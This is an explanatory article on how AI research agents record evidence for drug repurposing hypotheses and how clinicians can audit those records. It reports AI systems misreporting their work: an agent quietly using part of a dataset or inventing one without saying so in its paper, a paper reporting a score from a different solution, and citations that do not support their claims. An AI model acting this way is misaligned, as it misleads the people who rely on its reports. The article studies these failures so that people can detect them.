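# Evidence trails for drug hypotheses generated by AI agents, and how clinicians can review them

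## What clinicians are asked to review and what interpretability means here

A drug hypothesis is a proposal that a particular drug will help in a particular disease, or that acting on a particular molecule in the body (the drug's target, usually a protein) will help. Researchers have long drawn such proposals from laboratory findings and observations of patients. Software now produces them too, most recently through AI agents, which are language models that work in steps, calling tools such as databases, literature search or program code and using each result to choose the next step. The proposal comes with an evidence trail, which is everything the system leaves for inspection: sources, tool calls, intermediate results, written reasoning, final claims and the links between them. A clinician or another expert then has to decide what to do with the proposal, and can naturally start with the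 trail.

Many of these proposals concern drugs already on the market. Finding a new use for an existing drug is called drug repurposing. Mou, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reviewing the Computational Landscape of Drug Repurposing* that it attracts so much effort because a new drug often takes more than a decade and billions of dollars to develop and will probably fail anyway, whereas an approved drug has already passed safety tests for its earlier use. In one project they review, researchers searched a public database of side-effect reports for drugs linked to fewer reports of nerve damage from oxaliplatin, a chemotherapy drug, and kept those that also act on genes relevant to the damage. They identified simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, as a possible protective treatment and then examined it in experimental models and past clinical data.

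The search suits computers because it is so large. Two thousand drugs and five thousand diseases would give ten million pairs, and *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (2026) points out that the evidence on any one pair is scattered across databases, papers and trial reports. *DrugReason* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. One searches for paths from a drug to a disease in a knowledge graph, a database of entities such as drugs, genes and diseases joined by typed relations. The other has a language model write out a plausible mechanism from what it learned in training. Paths in a graph need careful interpretation. Mou and colleagues note that methods that look for clusters in such networks generally cannot determine the therapeutic direction of an association, so a drug that worsens a disease may appear alongside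 one that relieves it.

An invented example is the hypothesis that drug D, approved for another condition, will help in a disease that has no good treatment. The hypothesis depends on four links.

1. Drug D blocks protein P (the binding link).
2. Protein P is overactive in the disease (the disease link).
3. Blocking P helps in an animal model of the disease (the animal link).
4. A dose that patients tolerate reaches the diseased tissue (the dose link).

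D and P are hypothetical, but the structure is common. Each link needs its own kind of evidence: a binding experiment, samples from patients, an animal study, and measurements of how much of the drug reaches each part of the body. If D never reaches the tissue, it won't work there even if the other three links are well supported.

### How agents turn a question into a ranked proposal

*Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) places biomedical systems on a scale from chatbots to multi-agent systems. A chatbot only responds to a prompt. A system with retrieval fetches documents for the model to consult before it answers. A tool-using model can also call a calculator or a database. An agent pursues a goal over many rounds of actions and results, revising its plan along the way, and a multi-agent system divides the work among several agents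 with separate roles. In many of these systems, the language model only writes a structured request, and the surrounding software runs it, returns the result and keeps the logs. The quality of an evidence trail therefore depends heavily on that software, and a better model won't supply records that the software wasn't designed to keep.

Suppose a researcher asks such a system which approved drugs might help in the invented disease. *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general workflow in which a planning agent breaks the question into smaller tasks. One agent might query a knowledge graph for drugs that act on P while another searches for animal studies and a third looks up doses. The agents store intermediate results in a shared memory, and an evaluation module assesses robustness and uncertainty. In many systems, the orchestrator,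 which assigns the tasks, also assembles the final report. Here, the report puts drug D at the top of a ranked list, with citations under each claim. Some systems first put their candidates through many rounds of criticism; Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, refines hypotheses through a tournament. By the time a clinician reads that D reaches the tissue, the claim may have passed through several agents' summaries.

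The Virtual Biotech, which Stanford researchers published in *Science* in 2026, is a current example. According to the project's own page, a virtual Chief Scientific Officer agrees on the scope of a question with the user, delegates analyses to specialist agents and combines their findings. A reviewer agent evaluates the methods and claims and prompts further analysis where evidence is incomplete.

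The preprint by Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues (2026), also titled *The Virtual Biotech*, reports three applications. In the largest, agents annotated the outcomes of 55,984 clinical trials and found that drugs aimed at cell-type-specific genes were 40% more likely to move from Phase I to Phase II and 48% more likely to reach the market. In another, the system assessed the protein B7-H3 as a target in lung cancer and proposed an antibody that carries a toxic drug to the tumour. The third was a post-mortem on a terminated trial in ulcerative colitis. More than 37,000 agents extracted the trial outcomes for the largest application. Deutsches Ärzteblatt, in *„Virtual Biotech“* (2026), described a company of 37,000 agents in various departments, but in the preprint that figure covers only this one role. No clinician will read that many sets of notes, so anyone reviewing the 40% figure has to work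 from samples. Stanford presents the system's analyses as hypotheses that require further testing and validation.

### What the reviewer has to decide

Reviewers usually have to decide what to do next with a hypothesis, not whether it is true. The evidence they need depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

| Decision | What a mistake costs | What the reviewer needs first |
|---|---|---|
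| Discard the hypothesis | A useful drug goes unexamined | A broken link, confirmed in the source itself |
| Read further | Some hours of expert time | Claims that lead to sources the reviewer can open |
| Test in the laboratory | Money, materials and months of work | Sources that support the links the experiment takes for granted, and a result that would count against the hypothesis |
| Propose a trial | Participants carry risks for a poor idea | Independent evidence on every link, with human data on dose and safety |
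| Consider off-label use | A patient suffers harm or misses a better treatment | Evidence of benefit in comparable patients, weighed against the alternatives |

Discarding a candidate requires the least certainty when there are thousands of others to consider. Still, if a reviewer discards drug D because of one badly chosen citation, the fault may lie with the citation rather than the drug. Sending doubtful ideas to the laboratory is reasonable, within limits. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a candidate solution takes very little effort to verify. A biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partially informative, so a laboratory that can run five experiments must choose carefully from a list of two hundred candidates.

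The requirements rise most steeply once patients are involved. Ahn recommends interpreting the evidence on clinical agents by how far it is from an action that affects a patient, and the same approach suits the hypotheses those agents produce. A computed prediction that a drug will correct a disease process is far from such an action. *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, a review of AI in the genetics of brain development, states that such a result is not evidence of efficacy or safety. A trial can begin with real uncertainty because its purpose is to resolve that uncertainty under supervision, usually with a comparison group. Off-label use, the prescription of an approved drug for a purpose outside its label, has no such supervision or comparison group built in.

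Off-label prescribing is also easy. Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, notes that it is ordinary practice in children, often with doses extrapolated from adults. Repurposing is attractive because the drug is already on the pharmacy shelf, but this also means that a clinician could treat a patient on the strength of a persuasive report before any experiment has tested the hypothesis. The drug's safety record offers less protection than it seems to, because it comes from other patients and D might need a higher dose to reach its new tissue.

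### Two meanings of interpretability

When clinicians ask for an interpretable system, developers may think they want to see how the model works internally. The study of a model's internal workings is called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for it. The analysis must examine the model's internals, such as its activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input), and it must intervene on them to establish cause and effect.

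A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break one layer's activations into features a person can name. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case for clinicians in which a model concludes that a patient has acute heart failure, and the active features include fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart on the X-ray. From these features, a physician can learn something about which concepts the model was using at that layer, but not whether the patient has heart failure. Metzger and colleagues describe these methods as tools for auditing a model after the fact, and say they cannot establish whether its recommendation is correct or safe.

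A drug hypothesis from a multi-agent system presents further obstacles. Barez and colleagues observe that outsiders often cannot access a deployed model's activations. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that most successful explanations of model internals come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a full account of long-running agent behaviour as far beyond current capabilities. Even a full account would leave much of the clinician's problem unsolved, because whether D reaches the tissue depends on pharmacology rather than on the network.

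The other meaning of interpretability is a record that an expert can check. *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, which covers extracting information from clinical text, calls this auditability, the ability to trace the history of outputs and the processes that generated them. In its example, a system that extracts "3.2 cm mass in the left lung" from a radiology report also stores the exact position of those words, so a clinician can find them in the report. The neurogenomics review treats auditability as the minimum for clinical use. Its requirements include the input data, the model version, the uncertainty and the dependencies between pieces of evidence. Dependencies matter because three review articles that repeat one mouse experiment amount to one finding.

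*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which a model's intended users can understand why it produced its output. That is a sensible goal, but readers cannot tell from a fluent explanation alone whether they have understood the system or only followed a story. By the neurogenomics review's standard, a natural-language explanation counts only if a reader can independently trace its claims and find support for them. For someone reviewing drug hypotheses, a checkable record is currently the more useful kind of interpretability, although the written reasoning in it may not reflect what happened inside the model.

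### Five questions in order

A reviewer can put five questions to any claim in the trail.

1. Can a reader follow the claim back to a source or computation? (traceability)
2. Does the cited source support the claim? (source support)
3. Does the written reasoning reflect what produced the answer? (reasoning faithfulness)
4. Did the evidence determine the answer, so that the answer would change if the evidence were gone or reversed? (evidence grounding)
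5. Is the hypothesis true?

The order runs roughly from cheap to expensive. A yes to one question gives no guarantee of a yes to the next.

**From traceability to source support.** Ahn's review includes an oncology agent that Ferber and colleagues tested on 20 fictional patients with gastrointestinal cancers. Of its 245 response units, 223 were clinically correct, but only 194 of its 257 citations aligned with the claims they accompanied. Xu considers a real paper attached to a claim it does not support more insidious than an invented one, because a clinician can detect the mismatch only by opening the source. For drug D, the dose link might cite a genuine study that measured the drug in blood but not in the diseased tissue, and so did not show that the drug reaches that tissue.

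**From source support to reasoning faithfulness.** A model might favour D because the drug's name often appeared near the disease's name in its training text. The agent then searches for papers that support D, finds a sound one for each link, and writes a report that presents D as a conclusion reached step by step from the literature. Every citation supports its claim, but the report gives a false account of how the system arrived at D. This matters because the agent never searched for papers against D, so their absence from the report is weak evidence that none exist.

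The case is invented, but the gap it illustrates is recognised. Metzger and colleagues warn physicians that a model's step-by-step account gives the explanation that seems most fitting and does not reliably show what the model considered. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review for clinical chemists, likewise advises against assuming that a textual explanation represents the computation behind an answer. A reviewer who has checked every citation for D should still search separately for evidence against it.

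**From reasoning faithfulness to evidence grounding.** Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, deleted the gene PECAM1 from a dataset, then asked an agent which gene in the dataset identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The agent reported that PECAM1 was missing but still gave it as the answer, calling it "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark. The explanation appears honest, since the agent disclosed the gap and said how it had chosen, but the answer did not come from the supplied data. The answer was still correct, so a reviewer who finds that a system ignored its evidence has less reason to believe the hypothesis but no added reason to think it false.

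PECAM1 was an easy case because the agent admitted the problem. The relevant evidence will usually be in the log, but its presence is little proof that the agent used it. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) found that agents usually encounter the evidence that would discriminate between explanations but often fail to act on it. Reading the log more closely doesn't settle whether the agent used the evidence. Zhang and Li prove that for any recorded run there could be two agents that take the same steps and give the same answer, yet respond differently when the data change. To tell them apart, someone has to run a counterfactual test, which means altering the evidence in a known way and running the system again.

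**From evidence grounding to truth.** A system can follow good evidence faithfully and still propose a treatment that does not work. Vixarelimab, a drug aimed at a receptor component called OSMRβ, showed limited efficacy in an ulcerative colitis trial. People chose that target, but an agent reasoning carefully from the case for it could have proposed it too. The Virtual Biotech later analysed the trial and suggested signalling redundancy as a possible explanation, meaning that other signals can do the same job when a drug blocks one of them.

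Drug D could fail in this way even if all four links hold: it blocks P, P is overactive, the animals improve, and the dose arrives. In patients, a second protein could still take over P's function. None of the four links covers that possibility, so a reviewer who checked only the report's claims would have no reason to ask about it. Redundancy is still a hypothesis about why vixarelimab disappointed, and the Virtual Biotech's proposal to use biomarkers to choose patients for future trials is also a hypothesis. Reviewers need to ask the same five questions about both.

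## What the system must record during a run

A reviewer can answer the five questions only if the system saved the necessary material while it worked. Much of that material is temporary. For example, the list of papers a search returned disappears once the agent has chosen from it, unless the software keeps a copy.

### What a final report leaves out

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much harder review becomes without a run's logs and code. The study covered Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. A language model judged whether pieces of research contained certain flaws, such as selective reporting of good results. It was right 51% of the time when given only the final paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when also given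 the logs and code.

Two runs of Agent Laboratory help explain the gap. In both, the researchers had secretly mislabelled 30% of the test examples, so a score above 70% would be suspicious. In one run, the system reported 71%, and the researchers found in its code that it had used only part of the dataset. In the other, it made up its own dataset, and the reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. Neither run's paper disclosed the change.

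Something similar could happen with drug D. Suppose an agent has 400 patient samples to check whether protein P is overactive, but uses only 40 because the full file loads slowly. The report would still state that P is overactive in patients and cite a real dataset. Only the code or the log would record that the agent used 40 samples.

### The record, step by step

The table follows a run from the researcher's question about the invented disease to the ranked list with drug D at the top.

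| Step | What to save | What a reviewer can later find out |
|---|---|---|
| Question and constraints | The user's exact words, any files, and limits such as "approved drugs only" | Whether the system answered the question it received |
| Plan | Every version, with the reason for each change | Whether the system looked for evidence on all four links |
| Search queries | Exact query, database, filters and date | Whether it ever searched for evidence against D |
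| Documents retrieved | Every result, in order, including those the agent never opened | What the agent could have read |
| Documents read | The text that entered the model's input | Whether a claim comes from a full paper or an abstract |
| Tool calls | Tool version, inputs, settings, date of the data, output and errors | Whether someone else could repeat the step |
| Intermediate claims | Each claim, its author, and the passage or result behind it | Where the wording changed on its way to the report |
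| Disagreements | Both positions and the reason one prevailed | Whether the report omits a live dispute |
| Rejected candidates | Each drug, the step at which it dropped out, and why | Whether D's rivals lost because of an error |
| Final ranking | The scores, the rule that combined them, and the run each score came from | What first place means |

The system must record the exact wording of the question because agents can drop conditions as they pass work along. If the researcher asked for drugs that are safe in pregnancy and the planning agent shortened this to "approved drugs", D could rank first without being checked for safety in pregnancy, and each later entry would still look correct on its own.

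The system needs to record which documents a search retrieved separately from which ones the agent read, because an agent may see only a fraction of what a search finds. *El Agente Fármaco* (Müller, Ghazi Vakili and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery agent that works from a shared database. By default, the agent sees at most 20 rows of a query's result, with a notice if the software has cut the result short. This limit saves money and keeps the model's input manageable, but if a query about D's side effects matched 300 reports, the agent might have drawn its conclusion from 20 of them.

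For tool calls, the date of the data matters as much as the version of the tool. *DrugAgent* (2024) presents a system that weighs conflicting evidence on whether a drug acts on a target. The revised version of the paper dates the copies of its three source databases to April 2026. The month is useful, but if one of those databases corrected its entry for D on 15 April, a reader could not tell which value the agents had used. A release number or a saved copy would let the reader check.

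The system must also record the full output, because a score alone can mislead. In one of Müller and colleagues' case studies, the agent looked for molecules that might block a bacterial enzyme. The molecule with the best predicted affinity lay about 2.7 nanometres from the target pocket, which is far relative to the size of a drug molecule. The agent could detect this because it had the predicted structure as well as the score.

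Records of rejected candidates let a reviewer test the cutoffs. In another case study, the agent generated 369 molecules to block the protein PGK2 while sparing its close relative PGK1. Property filters left 76, requiring a contact with PGK2 left 58, and comparing predicted affinities for the two proteins left five. The last cutoff was a score difference of 0.477, or a threefold difference in predicted binding strength, since the scores are logarithmic. A reader can work out from the published scores that a fivefold cutoff would have left only two.

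A final ranking of drugs can be wrong even when every score is genuine, so it needs to identify the run behind each score. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) reran the code behind papers by The AI Scientist v2 and compared the results with what the papers reported. One paper reported a score of 25.39 for a solution that actually scored 22.79. The higher score was in the logs, but it came from a different version of the solution, made for comparison.

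### A sample log entry

An entry for the dose link might look like this invented example. Concentrations are in micromolar (µM), a standard unit for drugs in blood.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry, run and time | Entry 212, run 417, 12 November 2026, 14:06 UTC |
| Author | Dose agent, with model version and prompt version |
| Task | "Find out whether a tolerated dose of D reaches the diseased tissue" (from the orchestrator, entry 31) |
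| Query | D AND (tissue OR distribution OR concentration); literature database as of 11 November 2026; no date filter |
| Retrieved | 46 records (full list saved) |
| Read | Study K, full text; Studies L and M, abstracts only |
| Passage | Study K, results, paragraph 4: "Mean peak plasma concentration was 1.8 µM at 40 mg daily." |
| Claim | At 40 mg a day, D reaches 1.8 µM in blood plasma |
| Relation to the dose link | Partial support, in the agent's own judgement |
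| Evidence against | Study L: 97% of the D in plasma binds to proteins |
| Looked for and not found | Any measurement of D in the diseased tissue |
| Passed to | Report writer, entry 240 |

Suppose the report summarizes this as "D reaches the diseased tissue at a tolerated dose." A reviewer who opens the entry can see that Study K measured D only in plasma and that the report leaves out Study L. As a rough rule, only drug that is not bound to proteins can leave the blood and act on its target. Here that is 3% of 1.8 µM, or 0.054 µM. If the binding experiment found that D needs 0.5 µM to block half of P's activity, the available concentration is only about a ninth of what is needed.

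That is a serious objection to D, and the reviewer can find it in a few minutes because the numbers are together. It does not yet justify discarding the drug, because some drugs accumulate in particular tissues and the missing tissue measurement may be in one of the 43 records, out of 46, that the agent did not open. Without the field for what the agent looked for and did not find, the reviewer could not tell whether it had searched for tissue data.

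### W3C PROV, a common vocabulary

If developers each invent their own fields, reviewers have to learn a new format for each system, and software that checks one system's logs won't work on another's. A standard already exists. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) sets out the data model for PROV, the provenance standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality and reliability.

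*PROV-AGENT* (2025) describes PROV's three core classes: entities, which are data; activities, which are processes; and agents, which are the people or software that bear responsibility. In the sample entry, the passage from Study K and the claim about plasma are entities, and the agent's reading of the study is an activity. The dose agent and the researcher who asked the question are both agents, since PROV's use of the term isn't limited to AI.

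PROV then joins these with relations. The reading used the passage and generated the claim, and the claim derives from the passage. A program can follow such relations back from a sentence in the report to Study K. If a journal retracts Study K, the program can also follow them forward to list every claim that came from it.

The PROV standard needs additions for this purpose. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, proposes nine relations for recording what agents do. Two of them, support and contradiction, have no counterpart in PROV, because PROV describes how an item was produced, not whether its content agrees with that of another item. A plain PROV record could therefore show that the agent derived its claim from Study K, but not that Study K supports the claim.

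Wang and colleagues also distinguish relations by how they were recorded. The surrounding software can log directly that an agent opened Study K. A person or a model can infer afterwards that the study supports the claim. Or the agent can declare the support itself, as it does in the sample entry and whenever it writes a citation. Wang and colleagues consider the agent's own declaration the weakest of the three. If the log doesn't label how each relation was recorded, a reviewer can't tell which ones to check first.

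The order of entries does not establish that one step depended on another. Wang and colleagues therefore leave time order out of their relations and record it only as a timestamp on each item. They also found no reports of signed logs or similar safeguards against tampering in the monitoring and provenance systems they compared, so a reader has to trust whoever holds the log.

### M-Reason, a system built for inspection

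*Biomedical reasoning in action* (Wysocki, Wysocka and colleagues, 2025) describes M-Reason, a system built to gather and interpret evidence for cancer research. It is a useful example because its developers made inspection a main goal. M-Reason answers the kind of question a drug hypothesis depends on, such as what a set of genes means for patients, but it does not rank drugs.

1. The user enters a research question, its context and a list of genes.
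2. Three modules collect evidence in parallel. One takes clinical evidence on cancer variants from the CIViC database. Another takes evidence on how genes affect responses to drugs from PharmGKB. The third uses the tool g:Profiler for gene enrichment, which tests whether genes with a shared function appear in the list more often than chance would predict.
3. In each module, an agent called the BioExpert selects and interprets the relevant evidence, with citations. An Evaluator agent checks the result and answers "APPROVED" or "NOT APPROVED", with comments. The BioExpert revises until the Evaluator approves or the module reaches a maximum number of rounds.
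4. A Report Composer combines the three analyses into a report with separate sections for potentially new biomarkers and well-known interactions.
5. Three reviewers read the draft in parallel. One checks its structure and citations, another looks for bias and unsupported claims, and another checks that it answers the question. If any of them objects, the Report Composer revises the draft with the comments of all three.

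The orchestrator that moves work between these agents is ordinary Python code with no language model, so it can't silently reword a finding while passing it on, as an orchestrator that writes summaries could. A bug can still lose data, but it should lose the same data every time, and a developer can find it by reading the code.

Users can watch the agents' messages live in seven windows, then download the logs, prompts and intermediate outputs of every round. The earlier rounds may be more informative than the final report, because a report passes only when all three reviewers approve it, so readers of the final version see agreement. If an objection from round one is gone in round two, the Report Composer may have found better evidence or merely deleted a sentence. The log should also show whether an analysis left its module because the Evaluator approved it or because it ran out of rounds.

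Wysocki and colleagues tested M-Reason on four gene lists, from 13 to 82 genes, with 1,656 to 81,627 words of evidence. They ran each list five times. Human experts and a language model compared the reports and found that the same new and well-known genes stood out in every run. Important findings also remained in the reports as the lists grew longer.

On the largest list, M-Reason finished in about three minutes. A person reading the 81,627 words of evidence at 200 words a minute would need nearly seven hours, about 135 times as long. The comparison leaves out the time a person then needs to check the report.

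These tests measured speed and consistency, but not how often the report's claims were right. A system that misread a CIViC entry the same way five times would score perfectly on consistency. All the tests used one model, GPT-4.1-mini, so the reviewers may overlook the same kinds of errors that the writer makes, and reviewer agents do miss errors. An outsider could use M-Reason's record to measure accuracy, which would be a natural next study.

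### Design choices and their costs

M-Reason stores every output in structured fields, so a program can quickly list every claim that lacks a source passage, whereas a person would have to read a free-text log from start to finish. But fields capture only what their designer thought to include. Müller and colleagues' system, for instance, saves the settings it used to prepare a protein for simulation, including the acidity, which affects where hydrogen atoms attach to the protein. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the reason for such a choice may be missing, even when the model has the chemical knowledge to judge it. Adding a short free-text field for reasons would be easy, though it would hold only the agent's own account.

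**Input to the writing agent.** In many systems, the agent that writes the report receives the whole conversation, including abandoned ideas. *Biomedical systems biology workflow orchestration and execution with PoSyMed* (Süwer, Chervontseva and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower design in PoSyMed, a platform for running bioinformatics tools. Specialist agents write their results into a shared planning state, and a separate agent writes the answer using only the user's prompt and that state.

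The planning state gives a reviewer one place to look for everything the system supplied to the writer. If a claim in the answer has no basis in the planning state, the writer either misread the state or added something from its training. But the writer can't recover what the state leaves out. If an agent recorded "1.8 µM at 40 mg" for drug D and left out the protein binding, the writer would not have that information. The system therefore needs to keep the original results as well as the consolidated version.

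Once the PoSyMed platform publishes a version of a tool, nobody can change it, and each run keeps a reference to the version, inputs and settings. But when Süwer and colleagues gave its agents 120 questions, they found that an agent could skip expected steps, such as fetching or analysing data, and still usually answer correctly. They interpret many of these omissions as sensible shortcuts. That may be fair for routine questions, but a skipped step leaves no record, and someone reviewing a drug hypothesis would have to ask where the answer came from.

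**A shared database.** Müller and colleagues' El Agente Fármaco stores molecules, structures and results in one database, each with a record of how the system obtained it. It also records failures, with the error message and the number of attempts. This matters when comparing D with its rivals, because a rival may have dropped out when a program crashed rather than because it failed a test.

Müller and colleagues repeated one case study with plain tool calls to measure how much money and time the database adds. The run with the database cost $17.66 and took 2.97 hours, compared with $14.74 and 1.43 hours without it. Over the ten main requests, it called the language model 303 times instead of 103. The difference depended on the task. Choosing among 1,521 compounds cost $0.78 with the database and $2.03 without, because the agent did not have to carry the whole table in its input. A search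 made up of many small steps cost $3.76 with the database and $1.09 without. A better record is worth the extra three dollars and hour and a half for a hypothesis that may lead to months of laboratory work.

The chain-of-evidence standard from Meng and colleagues at Google requires every claim in a research paper to lead back to a source through recorded steps. It sets requirements for four types of claim. A citation must refer to a real publication whose content matches the description. A number must have a recorded output, such as a line in a log. A statement about method must be linked to the code that carried it out. A conclusion must follow from claims of the other types. In a report on drug D, "1.8 µM" would have to be linked to the passage in Study K, and "D is the best candidate" would have to be linked to the scores and the code that ranked them.

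Their system, ScientistOne, builds these chains as it writes. In the first draft, it tags every factual claim with a pointer to a log line, score or reference. A program checks that each tagged item exists, and a language model checks for exaggeration and contradictions. After the system turns the draft into a paper, a verifier checks the claims against their sources again. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1%) were within 5% of the value in the log line they cited, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms.

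Meng and colleagues also audited 75 papers from five systems, including their own. None of ScientistOne's 337 references were invented, while up to 21% of another system's references did not exist. ScientistOne still made one serious error, in a paper that described a method guided by a language model when the code contained none. The main tests involved computer-systems problems, not drugs. Google presents the system as an experimental prototype in Meng and Pfister (2026), *Science One Framework*.

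The verifier checks citations against the abstract of the cited paper, but the crucial measurement for D's dose link may appear only in the full text. ScientistOne also strips the tags from the finished paper, so a clinician who receives only that paper can't repeat the checks. A system for drug hypotheses should therefore deliver the tagged version too. *EviGraph* (2026) proposes a related design that stores the dependencies between pieces of evidence as a graph, so that the system can find and repair weak links during the research.

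**Machine-checkable hypothesis tests.** The most demanding design, from *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), prescribes the form of the model's reasoning. The model must compare every candidate answer with every item of evidence and mark each pair as support, oppose or irrelevant. It must reject at least half the candidates before stating its conclusion in a single line that a program can check. If the candidates were drug D and three rivals, and there were ten findings, the reviewer would get a grid of 40 judgements and could go straight to a doubtful one.

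Liu and colleagues tested the method on 200 diagnosis cases in Traditional Chinese Medicine. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 0.27 higher with the method, entirely because the model often failed to finish its reasoning without it. Two Qwen3 models that already followed instructions well scored 0.09 to 0.12 lower. A developer who adopts the method for a capable model may therefore get a clearer record but worse answers.

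The rule on rejections has another drawback for drug hypotheses. Even if all four drugs deserve a laboratory test, the model must find grounds to reject two of them. The grid would then contain reasons against good candidates that the model gave only to satisfy the rule, so a reviewer should check the rejections as carefully as the winner.

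## Checking whether the cited sources support the claims

With a complete record, a reviewer can trace each claim to its source and compare the two. The comparison is slow, but much of it depends more on careful reading than on specialist knowledge, so a pharmacist or medical librarian can do that part before a disease expert spends time on the hypothesis.

### The procedure, claim by claim

1. Split the report into single claims. "Patients tolerate D and reach concentrations that block P" makes three: patients tolerate D, D blocks P at some concentration, and patients reach that concentration. A citation at the end of the sentence may support only one of them.
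2. Open the source and confirm that it is the work the report names. A working link can lead to the wrong paper.
3. Find the passage. If the log stored a quotation, search the source for those exact words. Otherwise start with the results and tables, because an abstract leaves out detail and a discussion section may speculate. Copy the passage next to the claim so that a colleague can repeat the comparison.
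4. Judge whether the passage supports the claim, partly supports it, does not support it or contradicts it.
5. Check the source itself: whether it is a primary source, whether the journal has retracted it, and whether the species, dose and population match the claim.

For the dose link, "a dose that patients tolerate reaches the diseased tissue", the four verdicts might look like this.

| Verdict | What the researchers did in the cited study |
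|---|---|
| Supports | Found D in tissue samples from patients who tolerated 40 mg a day |
| Partly supports | Measured D in those patients' blood but took no tissue |
| Does not support | Measured how tightly D binds to P in a test tube |
| Contradicts | Took tissue samples from patients on 40 mg a day and detected no D |

"Partly supports" can mean anything from a rounding difference to a gap in the argument, so the reviewer should note which part of the claim lacks support. In the blood study, the unsupported part is the tissue measurement.

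If the report cites a review article for the binding link, the reviewer should follow that article's reference to the primary source, the original record of the binding experiment. This also helps the reviewer catch retractions, because PubMed, the main index of medical papers, marks retracted papers, but a review article that relied on one may carry no warning.

Mismatches in species and dose are easy to miss when the study is sound. Suppose the source cited for the animal link is an experiment in which 50 mg of D per kilogram of body weight each day helped mice. To estimate the equivalent dose in people, a standard conversion in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance is to divide the mouse dose by about 12.3. This gives roughly 4 mg per kilogram, or 240 mg a day for a 60 kg adult, which is six times the 40 mg that patients take. The citation supports the animal link, but the equivalent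 human dose is far above the dose for which the report has safety data.

Some claims cannot be checked against a passage in a source. If the claim is that nobody has tested D in this disease, the evidence is the list of searches, and the reviewer has to judge whether those searches would have found a trial if one existed.

### Citation precision and recall

Two measures summarise the verdicts. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

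| Claim | Citations | Citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Binding link | 2 | 2 |
| Disease link | 1 | 1 |
| Animal link | 1 | 1 |
| Dose link | 1 | 0 |
| D is safe over many years | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five citations support their claims, so precision is 80%. Only three of the five claims have support, so recall is 60%. Citing three more supporting papers for the binding link would raise precision to 88% (seven of eight) without adding any support for the dose link. A developer who reports only precision can therefore make a report with large gaps look reliable.

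Both figures also depend on what the reviewer does with partial support, and the choice can matter more than anything else in the calculation.

### Real papers attached to the wrong claims

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) measured how often biomedical agents cite papers that do not support their claims. The benchmark contains 12,553 unsolved research questions, such as whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. Jeong chose unsolved questions because a model can pass a test with a fixed answer key by reproducing the expected source without checking it. The agents could consult ten biomedical databases and search tools over up to ten rounds before answering.

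The audit covered 4,863 citations from three models that anyone can download, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Only about 35 of the citations (0.7%) had an identifier that led to no record. For 4,649 of the citations that did lead to a record, GLM-5.1 compared the claim with the title and abstract of the cited work. It rated the claim as fully supported in 37.4% of cases, partially supported in 46.7% and unsupported in 15.9%.

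One of the failures was in a model's response about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. The response included a PubMed number for the claim that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, but the number belongs to a real eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The 91% figure was roughly correct, and the response included the name of the right trial. A reviewer who found this error would have good reason to reject the citation but should look for the right paper before rejecting the claim.

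Jeong's first count of invented citations was more than ten times too high because the checking software treated temporary refusals by busy databases as missing records. Reviewers should retry a failed link before they conclude that a system invented a source.

The 15.9% figure is less certain than it looks. When Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a different developer, judged the citations, it found no support for the claim in 10.6% of them. The judges also read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support elsewhere in a paper. A recheck of 149 citations against the full text found no support in 16.1%, so reading only titles and abstracts does not seem to explain many of the failures.

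No medical expert has checked the AI judges' verdicts. A non-expert reviewed 50 citations, chosen to include many that the judges had rejected or disagreed about, and rejected 6. GLM-5.1 had rejected 18 of the same 50, and Opus 11. Jeong suggests that the AI judges may be too strict, or that the human reader may have accepted papers that were on the right topic but did not establish the specific claim. Only experts can settle which explanation is right. At least the obvious failures are real, since both judges flagged five of the six citations that the human rejected.

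Across 879 answers, Jeong found no detectable association between containing a wrong citation and meeting the benchmark's standard for using real evidence. A reviewer therefore can't rely on an answer's general quality to judge its citations, and needs to open each one even if the first few are correct.

Answer keys written by a language model can also contain bad citations. Jeong had a language model write reference answers for some of the questions. Nearly all the papers those answers cited existed, but about 74% did not support the claims. A hospital or company that tests a system against such answers could reward it for repeating their bad citations.

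### What these rates mean for four links

Suppose the report on D gives one citation for each of its four links, and errors occur independently. If each citation has a 15.9% chance of failing, the chance that all four pass is

(1 − 0.159)⁴ = 0.841⁴ ≈ 0.50.

| Judge and standard | Chance that one citation passes | Chance that all four pass |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, partial support accepted | 84.1% | 50% |
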